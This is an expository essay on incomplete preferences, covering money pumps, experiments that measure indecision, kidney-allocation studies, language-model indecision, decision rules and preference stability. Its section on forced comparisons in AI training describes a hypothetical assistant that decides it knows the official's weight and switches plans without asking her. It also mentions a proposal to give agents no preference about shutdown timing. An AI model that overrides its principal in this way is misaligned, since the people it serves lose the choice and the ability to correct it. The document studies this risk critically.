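But the policy allows her choices that no single weight fits. She could swap A for B, B for C and then C for A, all for free, because none of these plans is worse than one she has given up. An official with a definite weight would accept the first swap only if w were at most 0.5625, the second only if it were at most 0.4375, and the third only if it were at least 0.5. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) argues that such intransitive choices can be rational. If each swap cost $100, the policy would forbid the third,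 which would return her to A with $300 less, whereas the official with cyclic preferences would pay for it. Paying for the whole cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than making the same swaps for free.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal treatment that assesses whole plans of action in advance instead of single swaps. In the first pump, the official rules out the plan that ends with paying $100 for A, because another plan ends with A for free. Two acceptable plans remain, one ending with A and the other with B, whereas an official with w = 0.5 has only one. In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that, for his purposes, an agent's actual behavior matters, not which plans were acceptable beforehand. The difference matters for Thornley's proposal to deliberately give artificial agents gaps in their preferences, so that they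 have no preference about whether they are shut down sooner or later. The proposal could fail if a series of choices gradually removed the gaps.

In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth described incomplete preferences as those of a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. In 2023 he and David Lorell raised a different challenge, arguing that the members of such a committee can often gain by making an agreement in advance that leads the committee to act as if its preferences were complete.

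Suppose the town has two districts, with plan A in the north and plan C in the south. The official's two subagents have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a coin toss will decide which district gets an offer to switch to plan B.

| Subagent | Gain if the north switches from A to B | Gain if the south switches from C to B | Average gain from accepting either offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.3 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
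| w = 0.7 | −1.1 | +2.1 | +0.5 |

Without an agreement, one subagent or the other vetoes each switch. If they agree before the toss to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain half a point. The official will then choose B over both A and C, as someone with a weight of 0.5 would.

Settling on a single weight can therefore benefit the official, but only if she can foresee the offers and will keep to the agreement after the toss. The agreement also depends on the odds. If the north had a 90% chance of getting the offer, the subagent with w = 0.7 would expect to lose 0.78 points and would reject the agreement. An elicitor who later inferred a weight of 0.5 from the official's choices would be measuring the bargain as well as her preferences, and that weight might not apply to the next decision.

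## Measuring indecision

When the official has to choose between plans A and B, she will pick one even if she can't rank them, so her choice alone doesn't reveal a gap in her preferences. An elicitor could ask her whether she can rank them, but she might answer "I can't say" just to avoid thinking. Experiments on incomplete preferences therefore usually add a third option with real consequences, such as postponing the choice or leaving it to chance. Researchers work out how someone with complete preferences would use this option and look for people who use it differently.

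### Postponing or declining to choose

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money until a later session. Someone who knows which she prefers has no reason to pay for a delay. People did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". The usual finding that people are averse to risk still held after allowing for incompleteness.

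A person with complete preferences might also give up points to wait if she expects to learn something or to change her mind. Suppose the official thinks every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely and expects to know her weight by next month. Waiting is then worth 1.53 points to her, the value of learning w exactly. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) raises this objection to all experiments that use deferral, and adds that people may simply like to keep their options open.

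*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could decline. Those who had to choose made less consistent choices. Among those who could decline, most who sometimes did so departed from standard utility theory mainly by declining, and seldom by contradicting themselves. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard model did.

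Greater consistency is weak evidence of incomplete preferences on its own, because people can decline the questions they are most likely to get wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the official with w = 0.6 picks the worse plan 27% of the time, on average, across the three bus questions. If she skips "A or B?", the closest of the three, the figure falls to 19%, even though her preferences are complete. Some evidence also suggested that people in the forced group worked out their preferences as they answered, which narrowed the gap between the groups. At least some of the indecision may therefore have been temporary.

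A person who declines to choose between two options may be indifferent rather than undecided. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) separates the two cases by letting people choose more than one option, so that someone who is indifferent can take both and someone who is undecided can take neither.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used a different incentive. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from her choices between gambles, and her payment depended on the estimate. A person who couldn't rank two gambles could say so and leave the comparison to the algorithm, whereas an arbitrary answer might distort the estimate. About 40% of people used this option, though not often. People chose less consistently when they were forced to choose, and counting such indirect signs raised the share with incomplete preferences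 to as much as 98%. The 98% figure is much less convincing, because almost everyone makes some ordinary errors, which also produce inconsistent choices. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that a person who would like to randomise has no way to train the algorithm to do so.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked participants to make 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants knew the mix in one urn, which changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls. A colleague filled the other urn and kept its mix secret. Each participant picked a winning colour and won €15 if a ball of that colour came up. Participants could also choose a middle option, labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the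 choice to a fair random device.

Someone who thinks her chance of winning with the secret urn is exactly 45% is indifferent when the known urn also offers 45% and has a clear preference in every other row, so she should choose the middle option at most once. Someone who can only say that the chance is between 42% and 58% cannot rank the urns when the known one offers 45%, 50% or 55%, so she might choose the middle option three times. About half of the participants chose it more than once.

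Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to check whether these people were just ignoring small differences. Participants chose between a gamble with known odds and a sure payment, and hardly anyone used the middle option more than once. A third experiment raised the prize on the secret urn, and many people again used the middle option repeatedly. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), concludes that about half of the participants fit a variant of Bewley's model, and that mistakes or a distorted sense of probability cannot explain their choices.

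The second experiment suggests that people are undecided when they don't know the odds, but are seldom undecided about how much risk to take. This is hard to reconcile with Danan and Ziegelmeyer, who found indecision when people compared lotteries with sure amounts. It also limits what we can learn from the urns about the bus official, who knows what each plan would do but is undecided about what matters.

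*Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) comes closer to her case. People chose between €20 in a month and an immediate payment of €11 to €20, using a slider to set the probability of getting each. A person with standard preferences might be indifferent at one amount, say €16, but would take an immediate €17 without hesitation. The vast majority of participants gave both payments some chance at two or more amounts, and lowered the later payment's probability as the immediate one rose.

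Qiu explains this with a set of utility functions, which the person averages after applying a curve that penalises disagreement between them. In his example, a person gives equal weight to two functions, one valuing an option at 1 and the other at 0, and can have a sure alternative that both value at y. If y is between about 0.27 and 0.5, she does best to take the first option with probability

λ = ln((1 − y) / y),

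which is about 41% when y is 0.4. This person ends up with a definite ranking of every mixture, so her choices no longer show any gap.

Choosing to randomise doesn't prove that a person's preferences are incomplete. Some people with complete preferences prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone, as an investor may prefer a mixed portfolio. According to Halevy and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate the two cases by measuring how much people would pay for the random device. They took unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of incompleteness, since someone who really prefers to randomise should be willing to pay a little.

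### Asking for a range

An elicitor can learn more by finding out where indecision starts and stops. Suppose it asks for a comparison between plan A and a plan that scores k on both speed and coverage, for values of k from 0 to 10. The official whose weight on speed is no more definite than the range 0.3 to 0.7 answers "A" when k is below 3.4, "I cannot say" when k is between 3.4 and 6.6, and "the other plan" when k is above 6.6. As with the improved versions of plan B, the two switching points give the ends of her range.

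The elicitor needn't try every value of k. If the elicitor starts at k = 5 and halves the remaining interval on each side, seven questions are enough to place the lower end between 0.27 and 0.34 and the upper end between 0.66 and 0.73. Locating a single weight equally precisely would take four questions.

An official with a definite weight of 0.5 who cannot tell plans apart when they differ by less than 1.6 points would give the same answers. We can distinguish the two officials by asking whether they prefer a plan scoring 6.5 for speed and 4.5 for coverage to one scoring 5 on both. The official with a range of weights values the first plan at between 5.1 and 5.9, so she prefers it. The official with the definite weight values it at 5.5, only half a point above the second plan, so she can't say which she prefers. Cettolin and Riedl's experiment with sure payments served the same purpose.

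Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a test of the range method with real money. They planned for 117 people to compare lotteries with prizes of $30, $10 and $2, in lists where the chance of the top prize gradually rises. People could defer any row, but if a deferred row counted for payment, they would get a mixture of both lotteries. People who like mixtures could therefore produce the same ranges as people who are undecided. The registration gives no results.

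### Making an honest range pay

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use the width of such ranges to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. To measure incompleteness of beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with a lottery that has the same prize, and find the range of winning chances for which the person cannot rank the two. For the official who puts the chance of a new housing estate between 30% and 60%, the width is 0.3. Karni and Vierø prove that if sets of probabilities and utility functions represent her preferences, this figure doesn't depend on the prize or her attitude to risk. Incompleteness of tastes is the width of the range of guaranteed amounts that she cannot rank against a lottery with known odds, which depends on the size of the prizes.

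Karni and Vierø use modified scoring rules to encourage honest reports. A scoring rule bases a person's payment on her report and what actually happens, and it is designed so that she does best by telling the truth. In this case she reports both ends of her range. Halevy and colleagues use a related scheme. With the bus plans, for example, the official would state the two ends, and the elicitor would then draw k at random.

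- If k is above her upper end, the town gets the plan that scores k.
- If k is below her lower end, the town gets plan A.
- If k is in between, a coin toss decides.

Suppose she exaggerates and reports a range of 2 to 8. If the draw is 7, she gets by coin flip either plan A, which is worth at most 6.6 to her, or a plan worth 7, which she would rather have had for certain. But if she reports 5 as both ends of the range, a draw of 4 gives her plan A and a draw of 6 gives her the other plan, and in neither case does she prefer what an honest report would have given her. The scheme discourages ranges that are too wide but not ones that are too narrow, so the measured ranges are more likely to understate indecision than to overstate it. Cettolin and Riedl say the same of their own method, because an undecided person may just pick an urn.

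A town can't choose which network to build by random draw, so an elicitor there would have to rely on unpaid reports. These schemes are more useful in a laboratory, and Halevy and colleagues used theirs to look for indecision that a taste for mixing cannot explain.

In one experiment, people saw two shapes and could win a prize by betting on the larger one. For each shape, they stated the range of winning chances they considered equivalent to betting on it. They then picked one of the bets or a mixture of the two. Everyone prefers more money to less, so any indecision had to come from uncertainty about the sizes. A person with one definite estimate of how likely each shape was to be larger would report a single number for each bet, and the two numbers would add up to 100%.

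Suppose someone instead reports 45% to 55% for both shapes. A lottery with a 54% chance of winning falls inside both ranges, so she would trade it for a coin toss that gives her either the lottery or a bet on the left shape. She would make the same trade with the right shape. If her preferences are complete and she likes mixtures, she must also find an even blend of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery. But that blend gives her the lottery half the time and otherwise bets equally often on left and right, which wins 50% of the time. Her overall chance is therefore 52%, which is worse than the lottery's 54%, so complete preferences that favor mixtures can't explain her reports.

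Many choices in the experiment were consistent with a single definite estimate. The rest often didn't fit even very general models of complete preferences that allow a taste for mixing. Many people gave such answers in some rounds but not others, and they tended to take longer when they reported a range. This is the best evidence so far that some indecision reflects a real inability to rank, though, like the urn evidence, it concerns beliefs rather than values.

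### Choosing who gets a kidney

Indecision about values is more likely in moral choices. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group of participants had to choose a patient, and the other could also press "flip a coin".

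In the first study, 62 people with the coin option and 60 without it answered the same 15 questions. Those with the option used it in 30% of their answers. If flipping means that the two patients seem equally deserving, each flip should count as half a vote for each patient. The more popular patient then gets 77% of the votes, or 89% if the flips are ignored, compared with 83% from people who had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting the flips at the 1% level, although their test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent.

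If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who wanted to flip would have chosen the more popular patient when forced. On the question with the most flips, 35 of 62 people left the decision to a coin, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. The people who flipped apparently saw a reason to favour that patient but didn't think it was enough to decide who should live. On another question, 26 people flipped, and the forced choices suggest most of them would have leaned towards the less popular patient. An elicitor therefore can't use a fixed rule to convert coin flips into votes.

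People may also press the button for reasons other than indecision. Someone with complete preferences may think a coin flip is fairest because it gives both patients an equal chance. Others may not want to take responsibility for the choice.

### Predicting when people decline

The second study compared several explanations. Another 132 people with the coin option each judged 40 random pairs, and the analysis covered the 106 who flipped at least once. Every model gives a score S to each of the three responses and puts the probability of flipping at

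exp(S_flip) / (exp(S_flip) + exp(S_x) + exp(S_y)).

The models differ in how they set the scores. In the table, u is a patient's utility to the person answering and λ is a number fitted to that person.

| When the person tends to flip | Score for choosing x | Score for flipping | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are close in value | u(x) − u(y) | λ | 29 |
| The options are far apart in value | u(x) − u(y) | Twice the gap in value, minus λ | 11 |
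| Both options are poor | u(x) | λ | 8 |
| Both options are good | u(x) | Twice the lower value, minus λ | 22 |
| Neither option is better in every respect | x's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 |

A small neural network fitted best for 30 of the other 36 people, a standard choice model for five, and random answering for one.

The explanations make different predictions for the bus plans. For the official with w = 0.6 and λ = 1, if she flips because plans are close in value, she does so 57% of the time between A and B but only 35% between A and C, which are further apart in value. If she flips because neither plan is better in every respect, the figures are 90% and 98%, since the conflict between speed and coverage is greater for A and C.

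Of the five explanations, the one based on conflict is the closest to incomparability, and it was not the best fit for any participant. This is not strong evidence against incomplete preferences, because the model predicts indecision whenever one patient is younger but drinks slightly more. A person whose weights lie within a limited range would still have a preference in many such cases, and McElfresh and colleagues didn't test a model of such a person.

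People's answers were only partly predictable from the options. Each model learned from 20 of a person's answers and predicted the other 20. The models based on closeness and on two good options typically gave the actual answer a probability of 43% or 44%, compared with 41% for the standard choice model and 33% for guessing. The neural network fitted the first 20 answers almost perfectly but did slightly worse than guessing on the rest. With so few answers per person, some of the best fits in the table must be due to chance.

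### Indecision in language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave similar questions to nine language models that newer systems have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models chose to flip a coin far less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin-flip option with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

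When there was no coin option, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. But the human figure combines answers from many people, each of whom may be quite certain, while each model's figure comes from asking the same model 60 times. The models could also see their earlier answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't see them, it always chose to flip the coin in two cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank, so some of the models' decisiveness may come from how the researchers asked the questions.

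Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in the second kidney study and tested them on the remaining ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of the answers, up from 45% before training. All four learned to flip, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Flips placed at random would not have been much worse, with about 70% of them wrong if people flipped about as often as in the first study.

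The training questions described the patients but not the person answering, so the models could learn only what makes people in general hesitate. McElfresh and colleagues' results suggest that people hesitate for different reasons, so to detect when one principal is undecided, an elicitor will probably have to give her a way to say so.

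## Learning and acting when some options cannot be ranked

A range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the town official's weight on speed can mean that she has a definite weight the elicitor hasn't found yet, or that she hasn't settled on anything more precise. Both cases give the same set of utility functions, usually written the same way, but more questions will shrink the set only if she has a definite weight.

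*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) sorts methods by whether they treat incomparability as part of the person's preferences or as a result of having too little information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) complains that machine learning researchers often confuse the two, and points out that an elicitor can hold ordinary, precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are incomplete. In the official's case, the elicitor is uncertain about two numbers, the lower end l and the upper end h of her range. Good questions reduce that uncertainty, but they don't reduce the distance between l and h.

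### Learning from "I cannot say"

Plans A and C tie at a weight of 0.5, so if the official makes no mistakes, the three possible answers to "A or C?" mean the following.

| Answer | If she has one weight w | If she has a range from l to h |
|---|---|---|
| A | w is above 0.5 | The whole range is above 0.5 |
| C | w is below 0.5 | The whole range is below 0.5 |
| I cannot say | w is close to 0.5 | The range contains 0.5 |

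An elicitor who assumes the person has a single weight would treat "I cannot say" as near indifference, recommend plan B and expect almost no regret. An elicitor who allows for a range of weights would be less confident, because the person's range might run from 0 to 1, and B could then be 3.5 points worse than another plan under one of her utility functions.

From a single "I cannot say" about A and C, the elicitor can still learn that the official prefers neither of them to B, a plan it hasn't asked about. Her answer means that her range contains 0.5. She would prefer A to B only if her whole range were above 0.5625, and C to B only if it were all below 0.4375, so a range that contains 0.5 rules out both.

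Some methods reviewed by Cailloux and Destercke track such conclusions. They call one option necessarily preferred to another if every preference model that fits the answers ranks it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one such model does. "Necessarily" and "possibly" can also describe indecision. After the official answers "I cannot say", she necessarily has no preference between A and C, and she possibly prefers B to both.

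Finding the two ends of her range may still be useful. If the range ran from 0.45 to 1, choosing B could leave her 3.5 points worse off, while choosing A could leave her at most 0.9 points worse off. The elicitor can find the ends by asking her to compare A with plans that score the same on both criteria, as in the experiments that ask for a range.

When the elicitor doesn't know the form of the utility functions, it can learn them from the same kind of answer. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden functions, who picked one option if both functions favoured it and otherwise kept both options. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered the two functions, apart from rescalings that leave the choices unchanged.

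People also make errors when they answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers: "I prefer x", "I prefer y", "they are equally good" and "I cannot compare them". Suppose the utility of x minus the utility of y is d₁ under one utility function and d₂ under another. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

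| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| x | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| y | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Cannot compare | γ·\|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 + β |

The numbers α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. If γ = 1/√2 and β = 0, "cannot compare" scores higher than either preference exactly when the two functions disagree. With α = 0.5, the official would answer "cannot compare" 87% of the time for A and C, 56% of the time for A and B, and 20% of the time for B and an improved version of B worth 6, where there is no conflict.

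The extra answers make the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that the fitting problem is non-convex for every model of this kind that behaves sensibly in extreme cases, so a standard program can stop at a solution that is only locally best. They offer an efficient remedy when the model has two utility functions, but not when it has three or more.

More data alone cannot reveal the width of the official's range. Another official with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and twice the sensitivity to conflict would give every answer with exactly the same probability as she does. The elicitor can learn the middle of her range, but it must assume a value for γ to estimate the width, which matters most for understanding her indecision. With three or more functions, infinitely many sets fit equally well.

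### The cost of a forced answer

Suppose the official with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 is asked "A or C?", must pick one, and says C. An elicitor who assumes a single weight recommends C, with a maximum regret of 0.5 points.

Over her own range, the possible loss is much larger.

| Plan | Worth if w = 0.3 | Worth if w = 0.7 | Largest regret over her range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
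| C | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

If she had said A, the elicitor would have recommended A, with the same largest regret of 3.2. If it had asked nothing, it would have recommended B. The question makes the recommendation worse for her whichever way she answers, even though it was the most valuable question to ask an official with a definite weight.

More questions don't necessarily help. Suppose she makes each choice using a weight drawn uniformly at random from her range. An elicitor designed to reach certainty asks "A or B?" and, if she answers B, "B or C?". It recommends A or C 57% of the time, and each time it reports a maximum regret of zero.

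Discarding the official's undecided answers would be better than forcing her to choose. She states a preference only when it holds for every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so her stated preferences cannot rule out any weight in that range. After enough questions, the elicitor would narrow the possible weights to exactly that range and recommend B, with a maximum regret of 1.1. However, it would wrongly treat her as having one definite weight within the range, and it might keep asking her about A and C to find it.

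Collecting many forced answers can also reduce the harm. If she draws a new weight for each answer, she picks A over C half the time and A over B 34% of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting single weight is 0.5, which again leads to B.

These answers show signs of her indecision. At a weight of 0.5, B is half a point better than A, and an improved B worth 6 is half a point better than B. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts the same 38% error rate for both pairs. The official picks A over B 34% of the time but never picks the old B over the improved one, because the improved one is better at every weight. Benavoli and colleagues derive a general version of this pattern, in which the apparent noise grows with |d₁ − d₂|, the disagreement between the two functions. An elicitor could look for the pattern by repeating questions, but it would be hard to see with only one answer per pair.

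### Forced comparisons in AI training

Benavoli and colleagues call the usual way of training AI systems on human comparisons of replies "flawed from the start", because people have to choose one even when they find them incomparable. They worry partly that an AI assistant trained this way will stop deferring to people.

Their argument uses a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, in which an assistant can make a change, do nothing or let the person decide. The assistant loses nothing by letting her decide if she never makes mistakes, but if she sometimes does and the assistant is certain what she wants, it does better by deciding for her.

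Someone who has to choose between incomparable options will seem to make mistakes. Suppose the town has plan A, and an assistant has concluded from the official's forced answers that her weight is exactly 0.5. It rates B half a point higher than A and expects that, if asked, she would keep A 34% of the time, so asking her would lose 0.17 points on average. It switches to B without asking, although by her own standards keeping A would not have been a mistake.

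This is a real danger, but the conclusion depends as much on the assistant's certainty as on the forced answers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, an assistant that used only a single best estimate never deferred, while three versions that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulated people had complete preferences and occasionally made errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm forced answers do on their own.

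Letting people express incomparability doesn't guarantee deference either. Benavoli and colleagues state that if a rational person can do so, acting is never better than deferring under every one of her utility functions. There seems to be an exception. Suppose the town has plan B, and the assistant knows that a new plan scores 9 on one criterion and 3 on the other, but not which score goes with which criterion. The official knows, and either way the new plan is 1.7 points better than B at one end of her range and 0.7 points worse at the other. If asked, she keeps B because she doesn't prefer the new plan. But the assistant, not knowing which criterion has the higher score, expects switching to gain half a point at both ends, so deferring is worse under both utility functions.

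Some training methods don't force an answer. Drago and colleagues describe discarding undecided comparisons as a common workaround and cite an influential 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Discarding these comparisons loses information but doesn't invent a preference. "Flawed from the start" therefore seems too strong for a system that learns only which reply to favour on average, but it fairly describes one that must detect when a particular person has no preference, because forced answers hide this.

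### Rules for acting

After finding the official's range, the elicitor still has to decide what to do. The table shows how six decision rules apply to the three bus plans. U is the set of utility functions for weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discard only what every utility function ranks lower (maximality) | Keep x unless some y has u(y) > u(x) for every u in U | A, B and C all remain |
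| Keep what is best for some utility function (E-admissibility) | Keep x if some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y | A, B and C all remain |
| Minimise maximum regret | Choose x with the smallest max over u and y of [u(y) − u(x)] | B |
| Keep the status quo s | Choose x over s only if u(x) > u(s) for every u in U | Whichever plan the town already has |
| Defer | Choose x only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u and y, and otherwise ask the principal | The official decides |
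| Weigh the worst case against the best | Choose x with the largest (1 − α)·min u(x) + α·max u(x) | B if α is below 0.66, and A or C if it is higher |

The first two rules rely on little besides the official's preferences, and they rule out none of the three plans. If B were worth 4.9, and so never the best plan, the second rule would discard it and the first would keep it. Minimising maximum regret would still select B, because it could fall short of the best plan by at most 1.7 points, while either of the others could fall short by 3.2.

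The second rule also depends on how the elicitor writes down the set. The two functions at the ends of her range represent the same preferences as the whole range, but A is best under one and C under the other. An elicitor who checks only these two functions would discard B even when it is worth 5.5.

A more serious problem is that regret depends on how each utility function is scaled. If the elicitor multiplies the utility function for w = 0.7 by ten, the set still represents the same preferences. But B's largest regret rises to 11 and C's to 32, while A's stays at 3.2, so the rule now selects A. The original result relied on the convention that a plan scoring 5 on both criteria is worth 5 at every weight. This convention is reasonable for the buses, but it isn't part of the official's preferences, and careers or medical treatments may have no such natural scale.

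Keeping the status quo avoids comparing units, but it makes the result depend on history. Deferring to the official is useful if the range reflects the elicitor's ignorance, because the official can then name the best plan. If the range reflects the official's own indecision, she has no hidden answer to give, although she may want more time or may be the person who should take responsibility for the choice.

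A group that cannot agree has the same formal structure as a person who cannot rank some options. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, mention committees and families that prefer one option to another only when all their members do. A committee of two people with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would rank the plans as the official does. All six rules still apply, but minimising the largest regret requires comparing one member's loss with another's.

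Outranking methods don't use a set of utility functions. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified version of one such method, ELECTRE III. For x to outrank y, enough criteria must favour x over y, and x must not be far enough behind y on any criterion to trigger a veto.

For the buses, suppose speed has a weight of 0.6 and coverage 0.4. One plan outranks another if the criteria in its favour have a total weight of at least half, unless it is vetoed for being more than five points behind on a criterion. A then outranks B, and B outranks C. A doesn't outrank C because it is eight points behind on coverage, and C doesn't outrank A because only coverage favours it. The same five-point limit produced a cycle when it reversed the official's preference, but here it only blocks a comparison. The outranking relation still isn't transitive, so no set of utility functions can represent it. A would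 be the natural recommendation because it is the only plan that no other plan outranks, even though the method cannot compare it with C.

### Turning a partial ranking into a complete one

Another approach is to find the complete ranking that is closest to the incomplete one. Nishimura and Ok measure closeness by the choices that two rankings allow. For every possible menu of options S, they find the options that nothing else in S beats, first under one ranking and then under the other. They count the options that appear in only one of these two groups, and add up the counts:

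D = Σ over menus S of |M₁(S) − M₂(S)| + |M₂(S) − M₁(S)|,

where M₁(S) and M₂(S) are the two groups, the minus sign removes shared options and the bars count what is left. They prove that the closest complete ranking never contradicts a preference the person already has.

With only A, B and C, the closest ranking ties all three at a distance of zero, because the measure treats being unable to rank options the same as being indifferent between them. Suppose someone adds the improved version of B, worth 6. The official prefers it to the old B but has no other preferences. The closest ranking, at a distance of 3, now ties A, C and the improved B and puts the old B last. A ranks above the old B only because the improved B was added.

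The method can also assign weights that the person never chose. Suppose the options fill a grid of possible scores on two criteria, and a person prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one. The closest complete ranking then adds the two scores, which gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. These weights come from the spacing of the grid and from treating every menu as equally important.

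Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that no way of filling gaps in a person's preferences is neutral. They measure well-being by equivalent income, which is the income a person would need, with perfect health and social relations, to be as well off as in her present life. If she cannot rank her life against some of the alternatives, her equivalent income is an interval. They require a measure of well-being to satisfy four axioms.

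1. People with the same interval have the same well-being.
2. If both ends of one person's interval are at least as high as another's, her well-being is at least as high.
3. A rise in the upper end exactly offsets a fall in the lower end if the two changes are equal once multiplied by α and 1 − α, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.
4. If the interval is a single number, that number is the person's well-being.

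They prove that only one formula satisfies all four:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end.

The third axiom comes close to assuming this result, so the formula is not very surprising. More importantly, the axioms do not determine α. A different argument might, but it would have to be about how to treat undecided people, because their preferences provide only the two ends.

Suppose one person's interval runs from €800 to €2,400 a month, and another's equivalent income is exactly €1,200. The first person is worse off if α is below 0.25, and the second is worse off if it is above. A government that gives priority to the worst-off therefore has to choose α to decide which of them to help first.

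Burone and Decancq surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults and let them answer "Don't know" when comparing their lives with alternatives. About 26% gave that answer at least once. When the researchers used only the lower ends of people's intervals, two-thirds of the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know" at least once, and they counted as badly off mainly because their intervals were wide, not because their incomes were low. Only 42% of this tenth remained in it when the researchers used the upper ends. A rule that looks cautious can therefore move help from people who are clearly badly off to people who are undecided.

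The study does not explain why people answered "Don't know". Some may have found the trade-offs unfamiliar, and others may have had no settled view or thought that health and income cannot be compared. A few more questions might narrow the interval for the first group before anyone has to choose α.

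## Telling real change from noise and indecision

In spring the town official picks plan C over plan A. In autumn the elicitor asks again, and the official picks A over C. An elicitor who assumes that the official's weight on speed never changes will fit the single weight that best explains both answers, which is w = 0.5. At that weight A and C are each worth 5 and B is worth 5.5, so the elicitor recommends B. Whether B is the right recommendation depends on why the official's answers differ.

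| Explanation | Her weight on speed | Best plan in autumn | Cost of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.5 both times, so A and C tie and either answer is a toss-up | B | 0 |
| Indecision | No more definite than 0.3 to 0.7, both times | B, if she wants to minimise her largest regret | At most 1.1 |
| Change | 0.3 in spring and 0.7 in autumn | A | 1.1 |

Her two answers do provide some evidence of change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an official whose weight moved from 0.3 to 0.7 gives this pair of answers 92% of the time, and one with a fixed weight of 0.5 gives it 25% of the time. The pair therefore multiplies the odds of change by 3.7. But suppose only one official in ten changes this much between spring and autumn, and the other nine have a fixed weight of 0.5. Then the chance that this official has changed is 29%. Choosing A gains 1.1 points if she has changed and loses 0.5 if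 she hasn't, so A is the better choice only if the chance of change is above 31%. B is still the right recommendation, but only narrowly, and the elicitor cannot learn the one-in-ten figure from her answers.

Whether to follow her latest answer also depends on which plans are available. If the town could build only A or C, following it would lose nothing under the first explanation, because the two plans would be equally good, and would gain 3.2 points under the third.

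### How often people contradict themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, and in the larger of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the layout so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated questions. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

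Boerstler and colleagues measured response instability, which is how often a person departs from their usual answer when a question is repeated. Instability was 1% or less on cases where almost everyone agreed. For controversial cases, their abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, although the averages they list for individual cases run from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions, while some split their answers to a case evenly.

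These rates are unsurprising for close calls. The official with w = 0.6 would pick C over A 17% of the time through error alone. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would have an expected instability of 41%, rather than 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. If the official picks C five times and then A five times, her instability is 50%, the highest possible and the same as if she had alternated. Someone who changes her mind once, halfway through and for a good reason, therefore usually gets a higher instability score than someone who answers by tossing a coin.

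Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Answers were least stable when a model fitted to the person's answers gave the two patients similar scores. This link may be partly automatic, because the model was fitted partly to the repeated questions, so an even split on one of them would bring the two patients' scores closer together.

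The Bradley–Terry model predicts that most errors occur on close calls, so this pattern fits the error explanation. It fits the indecision explanation equally well, because the single weight that best fits the undecided official's answers is about 0.5, where A and C tie.

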